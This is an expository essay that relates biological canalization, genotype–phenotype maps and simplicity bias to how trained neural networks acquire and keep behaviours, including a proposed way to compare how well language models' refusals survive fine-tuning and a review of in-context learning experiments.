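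Rutherford and Lindquist compared Hsp90 to a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge and releases it later. While there is plenty of Hsp90, genetic differences accumulate without visible effect. Heat damages many proteins, which then need Hsp90's help, so less is left for development and the differences start to show. Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006), in *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, selected for and against one of the abnormalities, a deformed eye. The deformity became up to 120 times as common in some of their six closely related lines as in others, with no measurable differences in viability or lifespan.

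Specchia and colleagues offered a rival explanation in 2010. Hsp90 also helps keep transposons from moving, so a shortage of it might create new mutations instead of exposing old ones. *The “Special” crystal-Stellate System in Drosophila melanogaster* describes the main example, a fly whose abnormality came from a transposon newly inserted in the gene *noc*. It presents this mutation effect as an addition to Hsp90's buffering role, but *Silencing of Transposable Elements by piRNAs in Drosophila* treats new insertions as the more likely cause of the abnormalities in general.

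How far Hsp90 is reduced may explain much of the disagreement. Siegal and Masel (2012), in *Hsp90 depletion goes wild*, note that halving Hsp90, as Rutherford and Lindquist did, seems to be enough to reveal hidden variation, while transposons start to move only after a much larger reduction. They cite flies from a susceptible strain with half the usual dose of Piwi, a protein that works with Hsp90 to silence transposons. These flies had more offspring with outgrowths on the eye, but their transposons were no more active than usual. Similarly, a mild shortage of Hsp90 in yeast reveals hidden variation, and a severe one also causes cells to gain or lose whole chromosomes.

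Recent work on flour beetles adds to the case for buffering. Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025), in *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, reduced Hsp90 by silencing its gene in some beetles and giving others a drug. Both treatments led to some descendants with eyes less than half the normal size, which no one had seen in that population before. The trait persisted for generations without further treatment, and crosses and sequencing traced it to the same region of the genome in both sets of beetles. Two independent treatments would be unlikely to cause the same new mutation, so the variant was probably there already. The effect of dose is less certain. The low dose of the drug produced 1 small-eyed beetle in 226 and the high dose 39 in 764, but two repeats at the high dose gave rates below 1%.

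Siegal and Masel also doubt that Hsp90 is special. When researchers screened yeast for genes whose loss makes cell shape more variable, proteins like Hsp90 did not stand out. Buffering might instead come from the way many genes regulate one another.

### Buffering without a favoured outcome

Waddington believed that natural selection creates canalization by favouring organisms that reliably develop the best phenotype. A language model has no ancestors that survived because they resisted fine-tuning. If canalization required such ancestors, there would be little reason to look for it in trained models.

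Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington’s canalization revisited*, tested a weaker requirement in a simulation. Each simulated individual has ten genes that switch one another on and off. Its genotype is a table of numbers w_ij, each giving the effect of gene j's product on gene i. Development repeats the calculation

sᵢ(t + 1) = f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))

where sᵢ(t) is the activity of gene i at step t, and f squeezes the sum into the range from −1 (off) to 1 (fully on). If the activities settle down within 100 steps, the settled pattern is the phenotype. If they don't, development has failed and the individual leaves no offspring.

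The researchers started with 500 copies of one network and let them mate and mutate for 400 generations. To measure genetic canalization, they replaced one number in a network's table with a new random one, let the network develop again, and recorded how far the settled pattern had moved. As expected, networks became less sensitive to mutations when selection favoured one particular pattern, but this also happened when every settled pattern was equally good. In the second case, the patterns drifted far from the founder's, so selection wasn't preserving any one of them.

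Sensitivity to mutation may have fallen because parents with robust networks had more surviving offspring. Siegal and Bergman removed this advantage by letting every pair try again until it produced a network that settled, but sensitivity still fell. It ended up lowest in the most densely connected networks, although these weren't especially robust to begin with. The share of mutations that left these networks able to settle rose from 73% to 95%.

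Buffering can therefore arise without selection for any particular outcome, but every ancestor of the simulated networks had passed a test of stability. For training to produce buffering in a similar way, something would have to remove fragile solutions. The randomness of gradient descent might do so, since each batch of text pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, and a behaviour that small pushes destroy is unlikely to last until the end of training. The simulation does not test this hypothesis.

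The simulation may fit trained models better than animals in one way. Siegal and Bergman admit that it is hard to think of a natural case in which development must be stable but its result doesn't matter. This is common in training, because networks that behave differently on new inputs can score equally well on the training data.

### The heat shock and the breeder

In Waddington's procedure, the heat shock disturbed development without favouring any kind of wing, and his choice of parents set the direction of change. The heat also produced other abnormalities, such as flies he called "dumpies" and "miniatures", and he thought he could have selected for those instead. Both lines received the same heat, but opposite choices of parents led to 96.7% crossveinless flies in one line and 13.6% in the other.

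Sabarís and colleagues separated the effect of selection from that of heat by also selecting for extra veins without heat. The trait still increased, both in the mixed population and in the one inbred strain that had assimilated it. They could select without heat because some of their unheated flies had extra veins from the start. Waddington had no unheated crossveinless flies to choose, so he needed the heat to see which flies to breed from.

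The *breeder's equation* describes the response to selection:

R = h²S

S is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from the additive effects of genes. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. If plants average 100 centimetres in height and a breeder chooses parents that average 110, then S = 10. If h² = 0.3, then R = 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the offspring should average 103 centimetres. Canalization slows this response by hiding genetic differences. If no differences show, the breeder has nothing to choose between and S is zero.

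Fine-tuning resembles the breeder more than the heat shock, at least for the behaviour it targets. If developers train a model on examples of answering requests that it used to refuse, the loss directly penalises refusal, so resistance to random disturbances may do little to preserve it. Unlike a breeder, gradient descent also doesn't need a population whose members visibly differ.

Fine-tuning can be more like the heat shock for behaviours that the training data don't target. Training a model to summarise medical records doesn't directly reward or punish refusing to help with weapons, but it changes weights that refusal may depend on. The change in refusal is then a side effect whose direction no one chose, though it isn't random, because the same weights serve both behaviours. Canalization is more likely to predict these side effects than to predict how long a behaviour survives training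 aimed at removing it.

Developers sometimes do something close to genetic assimilation. They prompt a model to behave in a certain way, choose the answers they like, and train the model on those answers with the prompt removed. Afterwards the behaviour appears without the prompt. The procedures are similar, but this training changes the weights directly, whereas Waddington could only select among variants his flies already had.

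### A test for trained models

Suppose two models both refuse harmful requests, and researchers want to know which model's refusals are better canalized against a given kind of fine-tuning. The fly experiments suggest four conditions for a fair comparison.

The models must behave alike beforehand. Waddington's founding strain and the line he bred against the trait both had normal wings without heat, so their different responses to heating revealed something that their appearance did not. With models, it isn't enough to count refusals. A model that refuses with a probability of 99.9% and one that refuses with a probability of 99.999% will both usually refuse all of 100 test requests. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the first is at 6.9 and the second at 11.5. If a disturbance of strength d lowers this score by kd, what remains is

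m − kd

where m is the starting score and k is the behaviour's sensitivity. The second model could keep refusing for longer merely because its m is larger. Researchers should therefore match the models on m, so that any later difference reflects k. Language models matched before further training are the obvious material for such a comparison.

Both models must also receive the same disturbance, which means the same fine-tuning examples in the same order, with the same step size and number of steps. When Waddington changed the timing of the heat shock, the share of crossveinless flies in the line bred against the trait rose from 18.4% to 34.1% in one generation. Anyone who overlooked the new timing might have mistaken this rise for a sudden loss of resistance.

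The disturbance has to change both models equally on other measures. If one model barely learned the new task, its refusals may have survived because the model changed very little overall. Researchers can check how much each model improved on the fine-tuning data and how much its answers to unrelated prompts shifted. Sayed and colleagues made a simpler check. To confirm that their drug had worked, they measured the activity of a gene that becomes more active when Hsp90 is blocked.

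Finally, the test needs several strengths of disturbance. A very weak one will leave both models' refusals intact and a very strong one will erase both, so the models will look equally resistant in either case. A strong disturbance may also have a different kind of effect. Mild Hsp90 depletion seems to reveal variation that was already there, while severe depletion can create new mutations. Similarly, a short run of fine-tuning might expose a tendency the model already had, while a long run might teach it a new one.

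Researchers should also repeat the comparison with different random seeds. Waddington kept one main line in each direction, and the unexplained rebound in one of them shows how erratic a single line can be.

### Whether "canalized" only means "did not change"

A critic could say that the word "canalized" adds nothing, because it is meant to explain why refusal survived fine-tuning, but the evidence that refusal was canalized is that it survived. Dworkin (2005) found little or no consensus among biologists on how to define canalization and related terms, which makes the objection more plausible.

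The charge is correct whenever survival is the only evidence. Siegal and Bergman's networks show what independent evidence could look like. The number of steps a network takes to settle, which they call its path length, can be counted without mutating anything. Even among random networks that have not evolved, those with shorter paths tend to be less sensitive to mutations. Someone could therefore count the steps first, predict which networks will withstand mutation, and then test the prediction.

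The fly experiments fall just short of such a prediction. One of the inbred strains used by Sabarís and colleagues never assimilated the extra veins, while another did. The successful strain had 3.9 times as much genetic variation. Researchers can measure variation without selecting for veins, so the explanation isn't circular. But Sabarís and colleagues measured it because the successful strain had surprised them, and they compared only two strains.

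Researchers could predict the order in which a language model's behaviours will erode during fine-tuning by making small changes to the weights and measuring how much each behaviour weakens on the log-odds scale. Random noise may give misleading results, so they could also use weight changes taken from training on unrelated datasets. The first steps of the fine-tuning run itself would be less informative, because they would show only that behaviours that start to erode early keep eroding.

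The prediction also has to be more accurate than simpler ones. A behaviour may last because its starting score was high or because the pretraining data contained many examples of it. If either factor predicts retention as well as the measured sensitivity does, researchers don't need the concept of canalization. But "canalized" means more than "did not change" if sensitivity predicts differences in retention between behaviours with the same starting score and the same number of pretraining examples.

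## RNA folding and simple networks: why some outcomes are far more common than others

A trait can withstand mutation simply because an enormous number of genotypes produce it. Researchers can't count the genotypes that give a fly a normal crossvein, but they can count those that produce each outcome in short RNA molecules and very small neural networks. In both cases, a few outcomes account for most of the genotypes.

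### Counting RNA folds

RNA is a chain molecule related to DNA, with four kinds of base, written A, C, G and U. Some bases bond with others further along the chain, so the chain folds back on itself. The pattern of bonds is the molecule's *secondary structure*, or fold. The function of many RNA molecules depends on their shape, so *Degeneracy and genetic assimilation in RNA evolution* treats a single molecule as having both a genotype (its sequence) and a phenotype (its fold). Computer programs can predict the most stable fold from the sequence.

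A chain of L bases has 4^L possible sequences. *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* reports that the roughly 17 million sequences of length 12 produce only 57 folds. The 1.1 trillion sequences of length 20 produce 11,218 folds, an average of 98 million sequences per fold. But the sequences are distributed unevenly, and 95% of them produce just 10% of the folds. Each extra base multiplies the number of sequences by 4 but the number of folds by only about 1.8, based on an estimate in *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve*.

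The sequences that share a fold make up its *neutral network*. Two sequences in it are linked if they differ by a single base. If these links connect the whole network, a population can move across it one mutation at a time without changing its fold. Some neutral networks are in separate pieces, as *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes* notes, and a population can be stuck in one of them. Movement through a network matters because sequences in different parts of it are close to different sets of other folds. Two populations with the same fold can therefore respond differently to the same mutation, which is another example of cryptic variation.

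García-Galindo, Ahnert and Martin (2023) point out in *The non-deterministic genotype–phenotype map of RNA secondary structure* that mapping each sequence to a single fold ignores the plasticity of real RNA. They instead assign each sequence a set of folds, each with a probability.

### Why common folds tolerate more mutations

Biologists measure a sequence's *robustness* as the share of its single mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged. *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* defines the robustness of a fold as the average robustness of all the sequences that produce it.

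If folds were shuffled at random among sequences, keeping the number of sequences per fold the same, a mutation would preserve a fold about as often as the fold occurs overall. A fold found in one sequence in 4,000 would survive about one mutation in 4,000. Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2016) made this comparison for models of RNA and protein structure in *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness*. Mutations can preserve structures many orders of magnitude more often in the original models than in the shuffled versions, so sequences with the same fold must be clustered together.

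The clustering has a simple explanation, which *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* works out for biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins's computer program draws from a few numerical "genes". Some positions in a genotype matter to the phenotype and others are free to vary. Suppose an RNA fold leaves u of its L positions completely free and fixes the rest. Then the number of sequences n and the robustness ρ are

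n = 4^u and ρ = u/L, so ρ = log₄(n)/L

In a sequence of length L, each free position multiplies the number of sequences with the same fold by four but adds only 1/L to the fold's robustness. With L = 12, a fold with six free positions has 4,096 sequences and survives half of all mutations. If folds were shuffled at random among the sequences, it would survive about one in 4,096. A fold with eight free positions has 65,536 sequences and survives two thirds of mutations, so it is sixteen times as common but only a third more robust. In real RNA, some positions are only partly free, but robustness in 12-base RNA does rise with the logarithm of a fold's frequency.

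### A network small enough to count

Biologists also use artificial networks as genotype–phenotype maps. In *How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?* (2026), the genotype is the wiring of a small logic network and the phenotype is the function it computes. Neural networks can be treated the same way, with the weights as the genotype (one of the rival choices of genome) and the architecture as the map.

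Take a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and outputs 0 otherwise. Let the two weights and the constant b each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 settings. Two on/off inputs have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions that the unit might compute. Going through all 27 settings gives the following counts. A one-step change raises or lowers one of the three numbers by 1, within the allowed range.

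| Function | Settings | Average share of one-step changes that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 | 73% |
| Always 1 | 4 | 52% |
| Each of eleven others, including AND, OR and NOR | 1 | 0% |
| XOR, XNOR, NAND | 0 | – |

Thirteen of the sixteen functions occur, and one of them accounts for 44% of the settings. "Always 0" is more common than "always 1" only because a sum of exactly 0 counts as 0. With weights drawn from a continuous range symmetric about 0, the two would be equally common. NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) is missing because the allowed values are too coarse; w₁ = w₂ = −1 with b = 1.5 would produce it. XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1) and its opposite, XNOR, are missing because no weights let a single unit compute them.

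Here too, more common functions are more robust. At (w₁, w₂, b) = (0, 0, −1) the unit always outputs 0, and it still does after any of the five possible one-step changes. At (1, 1, −1) it computes AND, outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1. All three possible one-step changes alter this function, since lowering either weight gives "always 0" and raising b gives OR. A neighbour of an "always 0" setting has the same function 73% of the time, compared with the 42% expected if the functions were shuffled among the settings.

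The unit also has cryptic variation. It always outputs 0 at both (0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), so no test of its outputs can distinguish the two settings. Raising w₁ by 1 in each leaves the first always outputting 0 but makes the second compute AND. The first setting also shows again that robustness to random changes does not guarantee robustness to directed ones. No single step changes its function, but raising w₁ and then w₂ by 1 makes it compute AND.

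### Why common outputs tend to be simple

The most common function in the example is also about the simplest there is. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, argue that this is typical of a wide class of maps, and give an approximate upper limit on how common an output can be:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

P(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen input (a sequence, say, or a setting of the weights) produces the output x. K(x) is the complexity of x, meaning roughly the length in bits of its shortest description. No program can compute the true value for every x, so the researchers estimate it by how well a file-compression method shrinks x. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. The first, a, is positive and sets how fast the limit falls as complexity rises, while b shifts the whole limit up or down. (This b has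 nothing to do with the b in the unit above.)

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* illustrates the idea with a monkey typing at random on a keyboard with M keys. The monkey types any particular string of 1,000 digits with probability 1/M^1000. If a computer instead runs whatever the monkey types, the monkey can produce the 1,000-digit string 010101… by typing a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times, which has probability 1/M^21.

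The derivation starts with a common output and shows that it must be simple. Anyone who knows the map can list its outputs with their probabilities and give each a binary code, using shorter codes for more common outputs. A standard scheme gives an output x with probability P(x) a code of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so an output with probability 1/1000 gets about 11 bits. The map and the code together completely describe x. If the map itself has a short description, a common output must have one too.

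For RNA of 55 bases, which has about 10³³ sequences and 10¹³ folds, Dingle and colleagues put a at 0.32 and b at 3.2. Ten extra bits of complexity therefore lower the limit by a factor of 2^(0.32 × 10), or about nine. The limit fits well for most folds found by picking sequences at random, but it is only an upper limit, and many simple folds fall far below it. It also works poorly in tiny systems. In RNA of around 10 bases, the bias towards simplicity is much less clear. In the 27-setting unit, which is smaller still, the function that copies x₁ is no more common than AND.

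Simplicity bias, the tendency for common outputs to be simple, requires a simple map. The researchers also built a map from a 32 × 32 table of random +1s and −1s. It multiplies the input by the table and turns each result into a 0 or a 1, much as a layer of a network does. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the map was strongly biased, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The pattern of common and rare outputs came from the particular numbers in the table. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that researchers don't yet know which systems show simplicity bias.

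### Sampling networks at random

A neural network's architecture is simple in the required sense, because a few lines of code describe it. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) tested whether the bias appears in such a network. The *parameter–function map* takes each setting of all the weights to the function the network computes with them. The network tested had seven on/off inputs, two layers of 40 units and one on/off output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them.

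The researchers drew up to 10¹⁰ random settings of the weights, without any training, and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up again and again, and all the common ones were simple. If all functions were equally likely, the sample would almost certainly have contained no repeats. The frequencies fit a curve in which the function of rank r has probability 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸). On this curve, about one setting in 89 produces the most common function, and the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since a sample of 10¹⁰ can't measure probabilities below one in 10¹⁰.

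It has long been a puzzle why trained networks usually do well on new examples, since a large network can fit its training examples in a vast number of ways and most of them give wrong answers on new ones. If simple functions take up most of the weight settings, and the patterns in real data are fairly simple, then a network that fits its training examples will probably do well on new ones too.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by changing the strength of the bias towards simple functions. In one kind of network, spreading the random weights more widely makes complex functions more common. The researchers trained a narrow-spread and a wide-spread version on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. The narrow-spread network made far fewer errors than the wide-spread one on simple targets.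 Both did badly on very complex targets, as expected if a bias towards simplicity helps only when the target is simple.

The bias has to be almost exactly the right strength for simple and complex functions to be about equally likely overall. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If it falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 are together 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely as those of complexity 20. The wide-spread network's bias was too weak in this way. Its simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but it usually produced a complex function because there were so many more of them.

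The experiment also shows that the architecture alone doesn't determine the bias. Both versions had the same layers and connections but drew their starting weights from different ranges. When weights can take any value, we can't count the settings that produce a function, so we measure how much of the weight space the function occupies. That amount depends on which part of the space we sample.

### How much the optimizer adds

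Biologists have long argued over whether biases in the genotype–phenotype map can steer evolution. Stephen Jay Gould, quoted in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, wrote that if mutations produced variation equally in every direction, only natural selection could produce substantial directional change. But if some phenotypes arise far more often than others, the rare ones may never appear for selection to act on. *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns* attributes the length of the debate to the difficulty of separating the map's influence from that of selection, chance and history.

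Researchers who study networks have the same dispute about the *optimizer*, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Gradient descent might find good solutions because they take up most of the space, in which case almost any search would find them. Or gradient descent might itself be biased towards certain solutions. Researchers can rerun training as often as their budget allows, which they can't do with evolution.

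In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training in batches. Each run started from new random weights and stopped once the network made no training errors. They then recorded how the network labelled 100 new images, and counted each distinct set of 100 labels as one function. About 10³⁰ such functions are possible.

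They compared these results with the functions that random weights would produce if only the weights that fit all the training images were kept. Guessing weights until they fit all 10,000 images would take far too long, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the results under both methods. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.70% of the gradient-descent runs and 99.96% of the random samples. Average error on the new images was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random sampling, so the optimizer did not improve accuracy on this task.

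*Neural Redshift* (2024) discusses experiments in which Chiang and colleagues picked random weights, kept those that fit the training data, and found that they also did well on test data. The result holds with a different loss function but disappears with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions, which suggests that the architecture causes it. Mathematical proofs also show that randomly chosen networks can generalize. *Deep lifts* (2026) addresses deep networks with continuous weights and training data with wrong labels, a combination that earlier proofs had not covered in a general setting.

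The optimizer matters because training can only find solutions that its search can reach. When Valle Pérez and colleagues compared training with random sampling on their seven-input network, plain gradient descent never reached zero training errors, so they used two variants of it. Mingard and colleagues' 2020 experiments included an idealised gradient descent, with an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps. The functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the ordinary gradient-descent runs. The researchers suspected that the tiny steps were the reason. If they are right, step size affects which functions training finds, even when the architecture and data stay the same.

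Direct tests of random sampling are also feasible only with little data. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) describes the usual method, "guess and check", which draws random weights repeatedly until they fit every training example. A random function fits n yes/no labels with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in a million at n = 20. The proofs, in turn, may not apply to networks trained by gradient descent. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) used guess and check to sample the 1,000 networks on which it checked its theorem, because gradient descent might favour particular regions among the solutions, and the theorem would then not apply.

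The amount of training data may explain why the experiments disagree. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that random sampling generalized poorly in one set of experiments and well in another, and that the two used training sets of different sizes. They studied sizes in between, using a method from physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. In most cases, gradient descent's advantage over random sampling shrank as the training set grew. This fits the digit experiment, where gradient descent had no advantage with 10,000 images.

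For small classification tasks with plenty of data, the map seems to account for most of the results of training. The optimizer matters more when there are few examples. This is a reason for caution about fine-tuning, which often uses few examples compared with the number of weights it changes.

### Why this doesn't yet predict a language model's dispositions

Mingard and colleagues intend their 2025 results to explain only why networks generalize at all. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer introduces. Gradient descent probably also lets a network learn useful internal features, which they expect to matter more on large datasets.

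Outcomes are also much harder to count for a language model. In the digit experiment, two networks compute different functions if they disagree about one image out of 100. A disposition covers a huge number of functions, since a model can decline a request for a nerve agent in countless different words. Measuring how common refusal is would require estimating what share of the weight settings that fit the training text equally well refuse a whole class of requests. "Fit" also needs a new definition, because several words can follow the same passage and no model predicts text without any loss.

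Random sampling also ignores the order of the training data, because a sampler that accepts only the weight settings that fit all the data gives the same result whichever data came first. If the same documents have different effects early and late in training, each behaviour's share of the weight space can't explain the difference. It also can't explain why two random seeds lead to different behaviour, except as chance.

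The main obstacle is deciding what "simple" means for a model that has already learned a great deal. Suppose a fine-tuning dataset contains refusals to help with chemical weapons. The rules "refuse anything that mentions a chemical" and "refuse anything that would help someone cause harm" might both fit it. For an untrained network, the first rule looks simpler because it needs only a list of words. For a model that already represents harm, the second may be at least as simple.

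The derivation of the limit assumes a simple map, but in fine-tuning the map from weight changes to behaviour includes gigabytes of pretrained weights. It may therefore behave like the random table of +1s and −1s, with strong biases that have nothing to do with simplicity in general. The argument then shows only that the common behaviours are easy to describe *to someone who already has the pretrained model*, and nobody has a good measure of that kind of complexity for dispositions.

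## In-context learning: a behaviour that needs both an architecture and a kind of data

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. If a prompt reads "dax: red, wug: blue, dax:", a capable model continues with "red", although that pairing was not in its training data. Researchers contrast this with *in-weights learning*, in which training stores the answer in the weights. They first noticed in-context learning in GPT-3, whose developers had not tried to produce it. It is a good test of whether separating architecture from data is useful, because researchers have varied both and measured the result.

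### The induction circuit

Most large language models are *transformers*, networks built around attention heads. An attention head copies information from some positions in the text to others, and calculates from the text how much to take from each position. Two heads in successive layers can form an *induction circuit*, which accounts for simple cases of in-context learning.

Without punctuation, the example input is "dax red wug blue dax". The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "red" also records that "dax" came before it. At the final "dax", the head in the later layer finds the position with this record and copies its token, "red", to the output. The model can do this with words that were not in its training data, because the circuit depends only on a match between two tokens.

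### Bursty data and recurrent networks

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the conditions that produce in-context learning. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. A network received eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and then had to predict the label of a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training.

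In a *bursty* sequence, the character in the ninth image appeared three times among the first eight. A second character also appeared three times, so that choosing the most frequent label would not work. A network could solve the sequence by copying the label from the matching images or by recalling the label from memory. In the remaining sequences, the researchers picked the characters at random, so the earlier images rarely helped.

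To find out which method a network had learned, the researchers showed it two characters that were absent from training and randomly labelled 0 and 1. The network could learn the right label only from the examples in the sequence, and guessing would be right half the time. Another test used characters from training with no matching image in the sequence, so only memorised labels could help.

Transformers learned in context only if the data had both bursty sequences and many characters. In-context learning became stronger and memorisation weaker as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the images. Using 20 drawings of each character instead of one also favoured in-context learning. This surprised the researchers, because varied drawings make the whole task harder. However, they hamper memorisation more than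 copying.

Most of these networks learned one method at the expense of the other. The exception came from training on skewed data, in which the character of rank *x* appears with probability proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 0, all characters are equally common. At α = 1, roughly the skew of words in natural languages, the ten most common of 12,800 characters make up about 29% of all occurrences. Transformers trained at α = 1 memorised the common characters and still learned new ones well in context.

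Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that variety in the training data also matters in a quite different task. They trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The number of chains in the set helped determine whether a transformer memorised them or learned a method that worked for new chains.

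Chan and colleagues also replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary. They tried a simple version and the *LSTM*, a version designed to hold information for longer. They tested each with 2 layers and with 12, using 15 combinations of training settings in each case. None of these networks did better than chance at learning in context, even with bursty data and 1,600 characters. They were also no better than transformers at memorising, so a bias towards memorisation doesn't explain the failure.

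### Why the share due to architecture has no fixed answer

The ability needs both the architecture and the data, so it is misleading to ask how much comes from each. The following scores are invented, but they have the same pattern as these results.

| | Evenly spread data | Bursty data |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 10 | 10 |
| Transformer | 10 | 80 |

The average score is 27.5. Transformers average 45 and recurrent networks 10, so architecture shifts the score 17.5 points above or below the average. Data shifts it by the same amount. Adding both effects to the average predicts 62.5 for a transformer with bursty data, which is 17.5 too low. The prediction is off by 17.5 in every other cell too, and this remainder is the *interaction* between architecture and data. Architecture, data and their interaction each contribute 4 × 17.5² = 1,225 to the total squared deviation of 3,675, or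 one third of the variation.

Now suppose that everyone uses bursty data. The only scores are 10 and 80, and architecture accounts for all the variation. If everyone uses evenly spread data instead, there is no variation to divide. More generally, if a fraction *p* of training runs use transformers and a fraction *q* use bursty data, and the two choices are independent, then architecture's share is

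q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, this is 82%. Only the frequencies of the networks and datasets have changed.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about heredity and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one man lays the bricks and the other only prepares the mortar, comparing the volumes of bricks and mortar doesn't show who contributed more. Geneticists had tried to avoid this problem by dividing up the variation in a population instead of the trait itself. Lewontin replied that the result describes only the mixture of genotypes and environments in that population. A trait with a heritability of 1.0 can still change completely if the environment changes.

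Lewontin also pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. In the table, the variance of the four scores is about 919, but it rises to 1,225 if all the training data is bursty.

Lewontin allowed one exception, in which the effects add up. If transformers scored 20 points more than recurrent networks on every dataset, an experimenter could measure the difference on one dataset and apply it to the others. Architecture's percentage share would still depend on how much the datasets differed. Lewontin saw little evidence that effects in organisms usually add up this way. In one study of fruit-fly larvae, the genotypes that survived best at one temperature were often not the best at another.

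Lewontin thought the proper object of study was the reaction norm, which gives the phenotype for each combination of genotype and environment. The reaction norm is particularly important for canalized traits, because dividing up the variation seen in ordinary conditions would miss their sensitivity to genes and environment in unusual ones. Northcott later extended the critique, arguing that analysis of variance is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes.

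For trained models, the table is the equivalent of the reaction norm. The useful question is what happens to a particular network when its data change, and experimenters can answer it by exchanging datasets between models, as the next section describes. But even a complete table doesn't show which feature of the architecture matters. Taylor (2006) makes a related criticism, that Lewontin's own examples blur the distinction between effects on a trait and the measurable factors that produce them.

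### Other architectures

Transformers differ from recurrent networks in several ways, so Chan and colleagues' comparison could not show that attention is necessary. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, tested 13 architectures, including recurrent networks, transformers and several newer alternatives to attention. In their best runs, all 13 learned to solve tasks that required using the prompt.

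Lee and colleagues then repeated the Omniglot experiment in 1,512 training runs. No architecture learned in context when none of the sequences were bursty, and the results depended heavily on the architecture when all of them were. The recurrent networks tended strongly towards memorisation on average, but the best run of each type did learn in context, which contradicts Chan and colleagues' result. Lee and colleagues attribute these successes to lucky training settings. RetNet, one of the newer designs, learned in context in only 2 of 108 runs, although it had been among the best on the earlier tasks.

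The type of transformer also matters. When half the sequences were bursty, a transformer based on Llama 2 had a strong bias toward in-context learning, but one based on GPT-2 did not. The researchers suspect the difference comes from how the two designs represent each token's position.

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, tested multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers without attention or recurrence. These learned in context about as well as transformers did with the same amount of computation. The tasks were artificial, and it is unclear whether the result would hold for large models trained on real text.

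In-context learning therefore doesn't require attention. The architecture still affects how reliably a network acquires it from given data, so the table's score of 10 for recurrent networks should be read as a typical result, not a limit. The requirement for suitable data is better supported, partly because using the context gives a network almost no advantage on random sequences.

### How the ability fades

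The length of training also matters. Chan and colleagues stopped after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued some runs for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared, but memorisation gradually replaced it while the training loss kept falling. This happened even though every training sequence was bursty and copying the label from the context would still have given the right answer.

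Wider networks and networks trained on more characters kept in-context learning for longer, but deeper networks did not. A skew of α = 1 delayed both the rise and the fall of the ability, while α = 2 prevented it from appearing. Penalising large weights was the most effective remedy. With a suitable penalty, the ability lasted to the end of the experiment, though the networks memorised little or nothing.

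The researchers tested small networks, not large language models. They suggest that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural language may delay the loss. Still, the experiment shows that a behaviour can erode even when the training data never penalise it. Predicting whether a network will keep a behaviour may require knowing which alternatives the network is slowly learning, as well as how well the behaviour withstands disturbance.

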